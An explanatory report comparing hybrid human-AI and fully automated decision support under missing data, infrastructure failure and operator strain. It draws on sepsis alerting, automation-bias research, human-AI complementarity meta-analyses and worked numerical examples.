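# Hybrid and fully automated decision support under stress, uncertainty and infrastructure breakdown

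## What hybrid and fully automated systems are, and what can break

A decision-support system is software that gathers information, analyses it, recommends a choice or carries one out. Hospitals use such systems to spot patients who are getting worse, power companies use them to run grids, and carmakers build them into vehicles. A fully automated system decides and acts without a person taking part in the individual decision. In a hybrid system, a person and an AI share the decision, whether the person chooses, approves, supervises or only answers when asked. Either can outperform an unaided person when the data are complete, the network is up and there is no time pressure. It is much less clear how they compare in degraded conditions, when data are missing or wrong, links or power fail, or operators are under strain.

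Sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs, needs early treatment, so many hospitals use software that estimates each patient's risk, partly from laboratory results. Suppose a patient reaches a crowded emergency department with complaints so vague that nobody suspects sepsis or orders a lactate test, one of the blood tests that help to reveal it. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* (Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that some software could then show "low risk" simply because it has no result to suggest otherwise. The doctor sees the reassuring score and delays the test further, so the software is worse than none. The paper calls this loop an "awareness deadlock".

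Prasad and colleagues present the deadlock as a theoretical risk and did not observe it in a hospital, but the conditions for it exist. One published sepsis model filled in every missing result as −9,999, and its developers said that extreme values worked better than other ways of handling gaps. This makes sense because a missing test in a finished record is strong evidence of health. In the Massachusetts General Hospital data that Prasad and colleagues used to build their own models, 51% of the patients without sepsis never had a lactate test, compared with 1% of those with it. An hour after arrival, a missing test is much weaker evidence, because 29% of the sepsis patients had not yet had one. Treating missing results as a sign of health is not limited to AI. *Audit of a computerized version of the Manchester triage system*, a study of about 28,000 emergency patients, counted missing values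 in a standard organ-failure score as normal, "in agreement with clinical practice".

Neither the software nor the doctor is well placed to decide about such a patient. The software lacks the test result, and the doctor could order the test but doesn't suspect a problem, which is the gap the software was meant to fill. In other cases the person has the missing fact. The AI Incident Database (2026) records a press report about a hospital in Henderson, Nevada, where a sepsis alert prompted staff to give fluids to a dialysis patient. The nurse objected that fluids could cause a dangerous overload, and a physician ordered something else. This is one second-hand account, but a system that acted on its own alert would have given the fluids.

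The US FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out when software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device. Among other things, the software should show clinicians any missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs, so that they can judge the recommendation for themselves. The exemption does not cover software for urgent decisions, because a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to be able to review the basis for the advice.

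### Four stages and the degree of automation

Researchers often use a scheme published in 2000 by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens to describe how much of a decision a machine has taken over. It splits a decision task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing or recommending an action, and carrying the action out. In a hospital, for example, software draws attention to abnormal symptoms at the first stage, combines them into a diagnosis at the second, and recommends a treatment at the third. An automated infusion pump delivers the drug at the fourth.

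A machine can do more or less of the work within a stage. When choosing an action, software might list several options, pick one and carry it out unless a person vetoes it, or carry it out without asking anyone. The stages are also partly independent, so a doctor can accept a fully automated diagnosis and then choose the treatment unaided.

People can help at the early stages too. Prasad and colleagues built one sepsis model from the age, sex and vital signs that staff record for nearly every patient on arrival. They gave a second model the same data plus the answers to three yes/no questions and whether the patient had a major chronic illness. On a separate test group, the first model scored 0.77 and the second 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of sick from well. The gain is only suggestive, because the answers came from chart reviewers reading old records rather than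 nurses at a busy desk, and nobody tested the difference for statistical significance.

The degree of automation depends on which stages the machine handles and how much of the work it does in each. It rises when the machine does more within a stage, reaches a later stage, or both. This allows systems to be ranked, but not measured in a way that would make one "twice as automated" as another. Some pairs can't be ranked either. For example, software that makes the whole diagnosis and stops there does more of the early work than software that offers a few hints on treatment, but the second program helps at a later stage, closer to action.

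### Four ways to share a decision

In hospitals, AI usually advises and a person decides. COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego, works this way. According to Clinical Laboratory News, it monitors 150 types of data, from laboratory results to home medications, and alerts the nursing staff, who review the values with a physician.

In many driver-assistance systems, the AI acts and a person supervises. Tesla's Autopilot can steer the car, but it is rated Level 2 on the car industry's 0-to-5 scale of driving automation, which means the human is still the driver. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how this arrangement failed in 2016, in the first fatal American crash involving Autopilot. The system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep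 hands on the wheel.

A system can also act on its own in most cases and pass the rest to a person, which researchers call deferral. Level 3 cars do this when they prompt the driver to take over. Deferral works only if the software can detect the cases it is likely to get wrong and somebody is free to take them. COMPOSER only advises, but it includes the detection step. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* describes how it labels unfamiliar cases "indeterminate" and makes no prediction for them. Across more than 6 million prediction windows, it applied that label to roughly 20% of those from patients without sepsis and 8% of those from patients with it. Clinicians had to judge that 8% without a prediction, but they could see from the label that none had been made.

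In the remaining case, the AI acts alone, as in cars at Levels 4 and 5, which never need a human to intervene. People still design, maintain and repair such systems, so "fully automated" describes the single decision, not the whole organisation around it.

Wherever a person stays involved, a lot depends on reliance, meaning how often the person acts on the system's output or leaves the task to it. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined the use of automation as people voluntarily switching it on or off, and its misuse as over-reliance. Over-reliance, also called automation bias, means relying on the system where it is wrong. Kahn and colleagues and the FDA both divide it into errors of omission, where a person fails to act because no alert came, and errors of commission, where a person follows bad advice. The doctor in the deadlock makes an error of omission. The Nevada staff would have made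 an error of commission if they had given the fluids.

Relying heavily on a system can be reasonable. If the system is right 99 times in 100, a person will do well to follow it nearly always. Over-reliance shows up only when the system is wrong, and an ordinary test includes few such cases.

### What can break

Breakdowns differ in what is lost. A system can lose input data, as with the lactate test. It can also lose a communication link, which can cut the software off from its sensors or from the distant person meant to answer its queries. If power or computing fails, the advice stops altogether, and people may also lose the screens on which they had learned to read the situation.

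The AI can also keep running while its accuracy drops. A common cause is distribution shift, a difference between the cases used to build a model and those it now processes. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that sepsis alerts surged when the pandemic began. Such a surge may mean that more patients are very ill or that the model has become less accurate, and a hospital cannot tell which from the number of alerts alone. Finally, operators can lose the capacity to respond because they are tired, rushed or facing too many demands at once. As Michigan Medicine notes, even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only a limited number of alerts. The pandemic therefore threatened both the model's accuracy and the staff's capacity to respond. Real emergencies will often threaten several parts of a system at once, as when a power cut takes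 out links, data and computers together.

Any of these losses can be announced or silent. The system or its operator reports an announced failure when it happens, but someone has to notice a silent one. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) examined several silent failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One alert there reminded doctors to monitor thyroid function in patients on amiodarone, a heart drug that can disturb the thyroid. It stopped working when the drug's internal identifier changed in another system. People may complain about an alert that fires wrongly, but they have no reason to look for one that never fires. Wright and colleagues found that such failures are particularly hard to detect and that malfunctions often last a long time.

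They also polled chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee hospital software. Miliard, in *Clinical decision support malfunctions are widespread and persistent, AMIA says*, reports that 93% had seen at least one malfunction and two-thirds saw them every year. These figures probably understate the problem, since the officers could report only the malfunctions that someone had found. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, from 2025, describes similar patterns of malfunction still recurring across health organisations as software, policies and clinical advice change.

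Automation can even hide a fault that a person would have seen. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), called this camouflage. For example, a controller that opens a valve a little further each time the pressure drops will keep the pressure steady while a leak slowly grows. When the valve can open no further, the operator has to deal with a large leak without warning. Bainbridge advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously". COMPOSER's "indeterminate" meets that standard, while an unflagged −9,999 does not.

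### What a fair comparison needs

Finding out whether a hybrid or a fully automated system is better requires measuring the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, each in normal and degraded conditions. That makes six measurements, and many more if each kind of breakdown is tested separately. Without measuring the AI alone, evaluators can't tell whether the person is helping. This matters because a person and an AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone.

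Results from normal conditions do not carry over to other conditions. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that a commercial sepsis model was no more accurate than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients had received tests or treatment. The likely reason is that later data reflect what doctors already suspect. A test on complete records would have given the model a higher score for picking up those suspicions, but the patients who most need an early warning are those whom nobody yet suspects of having sepsis.

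Whether manual control or automation works better can also depend on the task. Bainbridge cites work by Ephrath and Young in which people did better under manual control when they had a single process to steer, but better with an autopilot in the complex environment of a cockpit simulator.

A system that does better in a test under normal conditions can still be less accurate overall if enough decisions fall in degraded conditions. Let *p* be the share of decisions that do, *N* a system's accuracy in normal conditions and *D* its accuracy in degraded ones. Its overall accuracy is then (1 − *p*)*N* + *pD*. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a fully automated system is right 95% of the time in normal conditions and 60% in degraded ones, while a hybrid system is right 92% and 80% of the time. The normal test favours full automation by three points, but the hybrid system is more accurate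 overall once *p* passes 3/23, or about 13%. If a mistake in degraded conditions does five times as much harm as one in normal conditions, the hybrid system does less harm overall once *p* passes about 3%. A normal test measures *N* for each system, but not *D*, *p* or the harm from mistakes.

### Bainbridge's argument

Automation also changes the person using it. Bainbridge's paper deals mainly with process industries such as chemical plants, with some examples from aircraft. She starts from a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates everything possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest. In practice, these are watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and Bainbridge argues that automation makes people worse at both.

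Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the process swing around its target. Someone who has spent years watching an automated plant may have become inexperienced again, and when the process swings, they cannot easily tell whether the plant or their own handling is at fault. They also lack a current picture of the plant. Manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one up, but someone summoned by an alarm does not have that time. They must take over when something has already gone wrong and the job requires more skill than usual.

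Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can alert the operator, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, using the same judgement that the computer was meant to improve on. This would be hard for a nurse using a model like COMPOSER, which draws on 150 types of data.

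Bainbridge's criticism is compatible with full automation. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary. If nobody could provide one and a failure would be unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. She objected to making a person the backup without giving them practice, and suggested a spell of hands-on control in every shift, or else time on a simulator. She added that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, are less hopeful about such remedies. They use "irony" for a solution that makes its problem bigger, and apply the word to training, procedures and design as well as to automation.

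Bainbridge argued from other people's studies and from observation. She did not estimate how much skill is lost or how fast, though later experiments tend to find worse performance after a failure when the degree of automation was higher. The operators of her day had mostly learned to run their plants by hand, and she reported a concern that automated systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. A trial that uses such veterans as the backup will overstate how well a hybrid system performs. The score for "person alone" therefore has at least two values, one for people who do the task every day and one for people who have mostly watched a machine do it and have to take over when it fails.

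## When adding a person to an AI improves decisions

Outperforming an unaided person can be easy for a hybrid system, because people advised by a more accurate AI can improve just by accepting everything it suggests. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* asks why a person should be involved at all in that case, apart from legal and ethical reasons. A harder test, often called complementarity or synergy, is whether the combination outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone.

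### What the experiments found

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) compared human-AI combinations with people alone and with AI alone, using 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Because the experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, error and quality, the researchers converted every result into Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation and corrected for small samples. Across 370 results, the combinations did better on average than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the person and the AI was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

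That average combines two opposite results. People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (*g* = −0.54). One study in the collection found both patterns with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI of the same accuracy. In classifying images of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

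Participants would also have scored 69% on the reviews if they had followed the AI on a random 78% of them and used their own judgement on the rest. That can't explain the bird result, because no random mixture of 81% and 73% reaches 90%. Those participants must have recognised some of the AI's mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. This hypothesis would explain the split, since in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

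The split comes from comparing different tasks, so it doesn't show that hybrids will do well in degraded conditions, even though poor data can pull an AI's accuracy below the person's. The bird participants may have known that they were good at birds, but someone whose AI has lost half its data without warning has no similar reason to trust their own judgment over the AI's. None of the study features that Vaccaro and colleagues compared was a degraded condition. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a closer test from 2021, in which Liu and colleagues gave human–AI teams cases unlike those the AI had learned from. On three difficult tasks, the teams did no better than the AI alone.

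The experiments are also old by the standards of AI. *Confirmation bias* reports that the overall loss disappears when the analysis includes only studies from 2022 and 2023, but newer evidence suggests that the loss persists. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read experiments on generative AI, and by October 2026 had 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better partner alone (*g* = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure shrinks to −0.20 without a few outlying experiments, and it rests on only 171 results because few came with a score for the AI alone. The researchers checked their agents' work only on small samples, so some errors in the data are likely. In clinical medicine, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration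 in clinical medicine*, likewise found that people working with a model did not consistently outperform the model alone.

Part of the shortfall may come from how researchers divided the work between the person and the AI. In most of the older decision experiments, each made the whole decision and the person then picked an answer. The 2026 analysis found better results in studies where the two handled different parts of the task, but those studies may also have differed in other ways.

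Most of the older experiments also gave people little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 10 of the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases and no practice. With feedback, human–AI combinations did slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12), and without it slightly worse (*g* = −0.17), but neither figure is clearly different from zero. Where the AI explained its answers, the difference was larger, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. The 0.30 figure comes from just 24 results and is also uncertain, and no study varied the feedback while keeping everything else the same.

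If feedback does help, it is hard to get in degraded conditions because breakdowns are rare in most systems. A person who gets feedback only in normal conditions will mostly learn that the AI is reliable.

### Counting the same evidence twice

In theory, advice makes a decision worse only when the person receiving it misjudges how much weight it deserves, which may be none. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) works out when this happens. In one example, a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of the patients who have it and wrongly flag 1% of those who don't. A flag from either one alone means a 6.5% chance of disease. If both flag the patient based on separate evidence, the chance is 83%. But if the AI only reread the test that the doctor had already read, its agreement adds nothing and the chance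 is still 6.5%. A doctor who took it as an independent second opinion would wrongly believe the chance was 83%. Treating overlapping sources as independent is called correlation neglect.

Their mathematical model extends this to partial overlap. A person and an AI both estimate an unknown number, such as the right dose of a drug. There are many small clues to this number, and each has seen some of them and reports their average. The more clues an average contains, the higher its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error. The precision of what everybody knew at the start is τ₀, the person's is τ_H and the AI's is τ_A. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person has already seen.

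A person who correctly combines their own information with the AI's estimate weights that estimate only by the new information it contains. The expected squared error is then 1/(τ₀ + τ_H + τ̃), where τ̃ is the precision of that new information. This is lower than the error of either the person or the AI alone, as long as each has some information that the other lacks. Full automation is therefore never the best choice when the person combines the two correctly.

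With correlation neglect, the error becomes 1/*T* + 2λτ_A/*T*², where *T* = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A. The second term is the extra error caused by overlap. The table applies these formulas to an invented case in which τ₀ and τ_H are both 1 and the person has already seen two-thirds of the AI's clues. Lower numbers are better.

| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Person who ignores the overlap | Person who combines correctly |
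|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.455 |
| 1.2 | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.469 | 0.438 |

In this example, the weakest AI slightly harms a person who ignores the overlap, and an equally good one helps. The AI starts to help at a precision of 0.67, and above 1.11 it does best without the person. Amin and colleagues prove that such an automation threshold always exists for people who ignore overlap, and that AI advice can harm them only when the overlap is above one half, so that the AI repeats more than it adds. When the overlap is very high (above three-quarters in this example), combining the two is never the best option, and whichever is more precise should work alone.

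The person in this model may double-count evidence but knows how precise the AI is. After a silent failure, the person no longer knows this. Suppose the AI in the bottom row loses clues until its precision drops from 1.2 to 0.5, with the overlap unchanged, and the person keeps giving it the old weight. The same arithmetic then gives an error of 0.63. A person who knew about the drop would have an error of 0.51 even while double-counting, so nearly all the damage comes from relying on the AI as much as before.

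Researchers disagree about whether the overlap between the clues used by people and AI will grow as AI improves. Amin and colleagues expect the overlap to stay fairly stable within a field, because an AI that draws more clues from the same pool will pick up clues people already use and clues they don't in the same proportions. New sensors or kinds of data would change the overlap. *Hybrid Predictive Ensembles* predicts that growing data will cover more of what people use, making AI predictions more accurate and more like human ones. People's predictions would then deserve little weight in typical cases. The paper treats atypical cases, such as those following a pandemic or a housing crash, separately because past data may not apply to them.

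### Why confidence doesn't settle whom to follow

A fixed rule for choosing between a person's answer and an AI's, such as following whoever is more confident, can do worse than the less accurate of the two. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) proved this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* for yes/no questions on which each party states a probability. They assumed that both parties are perfectly calibrated, so that when either gives a 90% chance, the answer is yes in 90% of those cases. They also assumed that the rule has no random element and that its designer doesn't know how the two parties' predictions relate to each other. Under these assumptions, a rule is guaranteed never to do worse than the less accurate party only if it always follows the same party, except that it may switch when the other is completely certain.

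A small invented example shows how confidence can mislead. A doctor and an AI assess 20 patients for an infection.

| Patients | Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate | Patients who are infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90% | 90% | 9 |
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 0 |
| 1 | 30% | 90% | 0 |
| 9 | 30% | 30% | 3 |

Both are calibrated. Each gives ten patients a 90% chance of infection, and nine of those are infected. Each gives the other ten a 30% chance, and three of those are infected. Each alone gets 16 of the 20 right. They disagree on two patients, and the more confident one is wrong both times, so following the more confident one gets 15 right. Averaging the two estimates also gets 15. Someone who had learned that disagreement means "not infected" would get 17.

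That last rule requires knowing how the person and the AI behave together, which is one of two ways around the theorem that Peng and colleagues identify. The other is independence, since independent mistakes tend to cancel out, but nobody can guarantee that a person and an AI will err independently. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) studied statistical ways to combine human and machine predictions made separately, and Berger and colleagues describe the gains from such combinations as well documented. But learning a good rule takes records of the person's answers, the AI's answers and the correct ones. Records from normal conditions may be a poor guide to degraded ones, where the AI may also no longer be calibrated.

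The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it does not show that hybrids usually fail, because a rule can do well in most settings and still break down in some. The exception for certainty also suggests a modest way to share work, in which one party decides and the other overrules only obvious mistakes. The Nevada nurse who objected to giving fluids to a dialysis patient had nearly that role.

### A worked comparison

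Suppose, again with invented figures, that a person is right 80% of the time in all conditions. The AI is right 90% of the time in normal conditions and 60% in degraded ones, when its data are poor. In the hybrid system, the person follows the AI in a share *r* of cases, regardless of whether it is right, and decides the rest alone. If the AI's accuracy is *A* and the person's is *H*, the hybrid's accuracy is *rA* + (1 − *r*)*H*.

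With *r* fixed at 80%, the hybrid scores 88% in normal conditions and 64% in degraded ones. Its score is a weighted average of the AI's and the person's scores, with the same weights in both conditions, so it cannot beat both of them at any mix of conditions. The AI alone is best when fewer than a third of cases are degraded, and the person alone is best when more are. At exactly a third, all three score 80%.

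If the person follows the AI in only 20% of cases when conditions are degraded, the hybrid's score in those conditions rises from 64% to 76%.

| Design | Normal | Degraded | Overall if 5% of cases are degraded | Overall if a third are | Overall if 80% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI alone | 90% | 60% | 88.5% | 80% | 66% |
| Hybrid, reliance fixed at 80% | 88% | 64% | 86.8% | 80% | 68.8% |
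| Hybrid, reliance drops to 20% | 88% | 76% | 87.4% | 84% | 78.4% |

If *p* is the share of degraded cases, this hybrid scores 0.88 − 0.12*p* overall, compared with 0.9 − 0.3*p* for the AI and 0.8 for the person. The hybrid beats both when *p* is between one-ninth and two-thirds. Its lead is largest, at four percentage points, when a third of cases are degraded.

A hybrid of this kind can outperform both the person and the AI alone if the person relies on the AI less in degraded conditions. How often conditions can be degraded for this to hold depends on the size of the drop in reliance, and a small drop leaves only a narrow range. If reliance falls to 60% instead of 20%, the hybrid does better than both when 20% to 40% of cases are degraded. An ideal hybrid would follow the AI completely in normal conditions and ignore it in degraded ones, and would outperform both partners at any mix of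 the two conditions. That requires someone to know which conditions apply, which people learn from an announced failure but not from a silent one. Even people who know about a failure may not adjust their reliance enough.

In this example, full automation is more accurate than the hybrid if fewer than one case in nine is degraded, because the hybrid is two points less accurate in normal conditions and degraded cases are too rare to make up the difference. But if mistakes in degraded conditions again do five times the harm, the hybrid does the least harm when about 2% to 29% of cases are degraded, and the person alone does the least harm above that range.

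### When the person gets worse too

The example assumes that the person's accuracy stays at 80% in degraded conditions. That is optimistic, because a power cut or a missing test can also deprive the person of information, and an operator who has mostly watched the machine may be out of practice. If the person's accuracy falls to 70%, the hybrid with 20% reliance scores 68% in degraded conditions. It is then the most accurate of the three when between 20% and 80% of cases are degraded, but its largest lead shrinks to three percentage points.

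If the person falls to 60%, level with the AI, the hybrid can't beat the AI under any mix of conditions. If the person falls to 50%, cutting reliance on the AI makes the hybrid worse. In degraded conditions, a hybrid that kept following the AI in 80% of cases would score 58%, while one that cut this to 20% would score 52%. So reliance should depend on which partner is doing better at the time. A warning that the AI is performing poorly is not enough reason for an exhausted operator to take over.

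### When both make the same mistakes

The person and the AI may also err on the same cases. This doesn't affect the scores above, because the person in the example follows the AI without regard to whether it is right, but it limits what a more discerning person could gain. If their mistakes were independent, at least one of them would be right in 98% of normal cases and 92% of degraded ones, and someone who always knew which one to follow could reach those scores. If their mistakes overlapped as much as possible, the limits would be 90% and 80%, no better than following the stronger partner in each condition.

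Real figures fall in between. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) put 3,957 questions to people and AI models, many of them about whether an AI had behaved safely or honestly. Panels of three unaided people were right 62.5% of the time and the model Sonnet 65.3%. On 12.7% of the questions the people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so a judge who always picked the right answer when the two differed would have reached 78.0%. If the people's mistakes had been independent of Sonnet's, the 12.7% would have been nearly 22%. The room for improvement was still large, but Shi and colleagues had deliberately chosen tasks on which both people and models make mistakes.

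Shi and colleagues also tested whether that room for improvement could be used in practice. On questions the model answered wrongly, unaided panels got 36.7% right, while panels that saw three candidate answers from the model, with reasons, got 20.6% right. Overall accuracy hardly changed. They caution that this comparison does not prove that the assistance caused the drop. If it did, the worked example overestimates the hybrid's performance, because it assumes that seeing the AI's answer does not impair the judgement of people who reject it. Automatic rules for choosing between human and AI answers did not help much either. Across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and type of assistance, even the best rule for each combination scored an average of 0.3 percentage points below the better single source.

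Shared mistakes matter most when nobody knows how good the AI currently is. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) studied the case of a person who knows their own accuracy and how the AI's forecasts relate to their own, but knows only a lower limit on how well the AI tracks the truth. If the two tend to err in opposite directions, the person can be sure of improving by giving the AI a small weight. If they tend to err in the same direction, the person can be sure of this only when the AI is good enough, or the person bad enough, to outweigh the shared error. Someone whose AI may have failed silently is in a similar position, but may not be sure of even the lower limit.

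Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5. The human and AI errors had a correlation of 0.96 on a set of forecasting questions and 0.22 on predictions of social science experiment results, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Some correlation is expected because a surprising event makes everybody's forecast wrong at once. The researchers tried to reduce the correlation by changing the instructions, for example by telling the model to argue against the obvious view. Only one of 12 combinations of instructions and task made the correlation negative, and in that case the gain from adding the AI was slight.

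## How AI performs with missing, wrong or unfamiliar data

The worked comparison above used an assumed drop in the AI's accuracy from 90% to 60% when its data are poor. Measured drops range from almost zero to near-total. The size of the drop depends largely on which input is missing, why it is missing and how the software handles its absence.

### From a bad input to a bad answer

Many prediction models need a value in every field. If a blood test is missing, the software fills in a value using a method its developers chose, such as taking an average, reusing the patient's last result or estimating from the other fields. Using an average can make an abnormal patient look typical, while reusing an old result hides any change since that test. Other models can calculate without the missing field. This avoids an invented value, but the prediction rests on less evidence, and a risk score of 20%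 looks the same on the screen however many results it was based on.

Rules triggered by empty fields don't catch stale or corrupted values. Suppose a power line can safely carry 100 megawatts, and an automatic controller calculates from a demand forecast that the line is carrying 90, so it takes no action. If demand has risen since the forecast and the real flow is 105 megawatts, the line is overloaded and may disconnect. Its power then shifts to other lines, which may also overload.

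*Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (Hu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) measures how errors in demand estimates affect automated controllers in a simplified simulation of a transmission network. The researchers trained the controllers, froze them so they couldn't learn further, and then gave them the raw demand estimate, an estimate corrected with fresh but noisy measurements, or the true demand. The correction brought performance closer to what the controllers achieved with true data, and it helped more when demand was more uncertain than in training. The controllers were identical throughout, so the differences in performance came entirely from the data. No human operators took part, so the study doesn't show whether people would have coped better with the raw estimate.

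Missing data can also make a model's validation results misleading. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (2025) uses "validation bias" to mean the difference between how a model performs in use and how it performs in validation, where evaluators may have handled missing values differently. For example, evaluators working from finished records might estimate a missing result from later ones, which a live system doesn't have yet.

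### Data missing for a reason

Suppose a flood raises the water by one metre at 90 river gauges and by five metres at another ten, so the average rise is 1.4 metres. If ten gauges fail at random, the other 90 will still average about 1.4 metres, with a little more uncertainty. If the flood destroys the ten gauges where the water rose five metres, the other 90 will average one metre. Software that fills the gaps with that average will underestimate the rise at those ten sites by four metres.

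Statisticians call such data "missing not at random" because the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. Collecting more data from gauges with the same weakness would make the estimate look more precise but leave it just as wrong.

A model can learn from which data are missing. Some sepsis models, for example, treat a missing lactate test as a sign of health. This works as long as the result is missing because doctors saw no need for the test. If the link to the laboratory fails, the lactate field will be empty for every patient, and the model will treat that as a sign of health even in patients whose doctors were worried enough to order the test.

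Patients also leave out information. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) gives the example of a 41-year-old woman who tells a consumer triage tool that she has had a headache since the day before. A doctor would check whether the pain came on suddenly, which can be a sign of bleeding around the brain, but the tool doesn't. The paper's term for the missing skill is "reasoning from silence", which means recognising that a patient may not have mentioned a symptom because nobody asked about it.

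### Tests that take information away

The most direct test of how AI handles missing data is to delete part of a case file and measure how much accuracy drops. *MedClarify* (2026) did this with a language model and published patient cases. Diagnostic accuracy fell most without the results that reach a doctor through machines and networks, dropping 19.8 percentage points without laboratory results and 16.6 without imaging results. Removing the symptoms lowered it by only 7.2 points.

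A lower score is less dangerous if the model declines to answer when it has too little information. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with medical scoring rules, which show exactly whether the missing facts matter. One rule estimates stroke risk in people with an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two for an earlier stroke. Two or more points mean high risk. A 78-year-old with high blood pressure already has two points, so the missing facts can't change the result. If a 78-year-old has none of the other conditions but their stroke history is unknown, they could have one point or three, so the only right answer is "unable to determine".

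With complete information, the eight language models were right 93% to 100% of the time. When missing facts left a case open, they were right only 11% to 64% of the time if asked just for a verdict. Of the 125 errors that the researchers examined, 82% came from assuming a plausible value for the missing item. Asking the models to reason first and to withhold a verdict when unsure raised accuracy on open cases to between 43% and 86%, but it also made some models decline cases that they could have settled. Llama 4 Maverick scored best on open cases with these instructions, but its score on cases that it could have settled fell from 81% to 62%.

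Stronger models have since replaced all eight, and Watanabe and colleagues assumed a 100% score for doctors but didn't test any doctors. For rules like these, a few lines of ordinary code can fix the weakness by computing the lowest and highest possible totals and checking whether both fall on the same side of the threshold, but most medical judgements have no such formula.

Models sometimes lack information because they don't ask for it. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) let 32 models request clinical information one item at a time. They obtained 57% of the available diagnostic information in the first round but only 26% in the third, where several models requested one or two items before answering. Models that gathered more information also tended to be more accurate, although this may be because better models are better at both.

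### People facing the same gaps

None of those experiments shows that people do better than AI with incomplete data, and the AI did better in the best-known direct comparison. *Superhuman performance of a large language model* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's o1 model with two experienced doctors on 79 real emergency patients in Boston, using the records available at three moments. Other doctors, who did not know which answers came from the AI, judged whether each list of possible diagnoses contained the right one or something very close.

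| Information available | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival (triage) | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| After an emergency doctor's assessment | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The model scored 14 points lower with the thinnest records than with the fullest, and the doctors scored 20 to 22 points lower. The model's lead over the better doctor at triage was only nine patients, so its exact size is uncertain. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) gives similar figures from the version later published in *Science*, 67% for the model and 55% for physicians. The model may do better than doctors with little information because it can list many conditions that fit a few facts, while a doctor reading a short note may think of only the most common ones.

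Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) points out that the AI relied on text alone, while clinicians at work also use images, sounds and nonverbal cues. The two doctors in the experiment also had only the records, so the comparison leaves out information that doctors normally have. Seeing the patient probably matters most at triage, when the record contains little. Information that staff have not yet gathered is also a milder problem than a record that is wrong.

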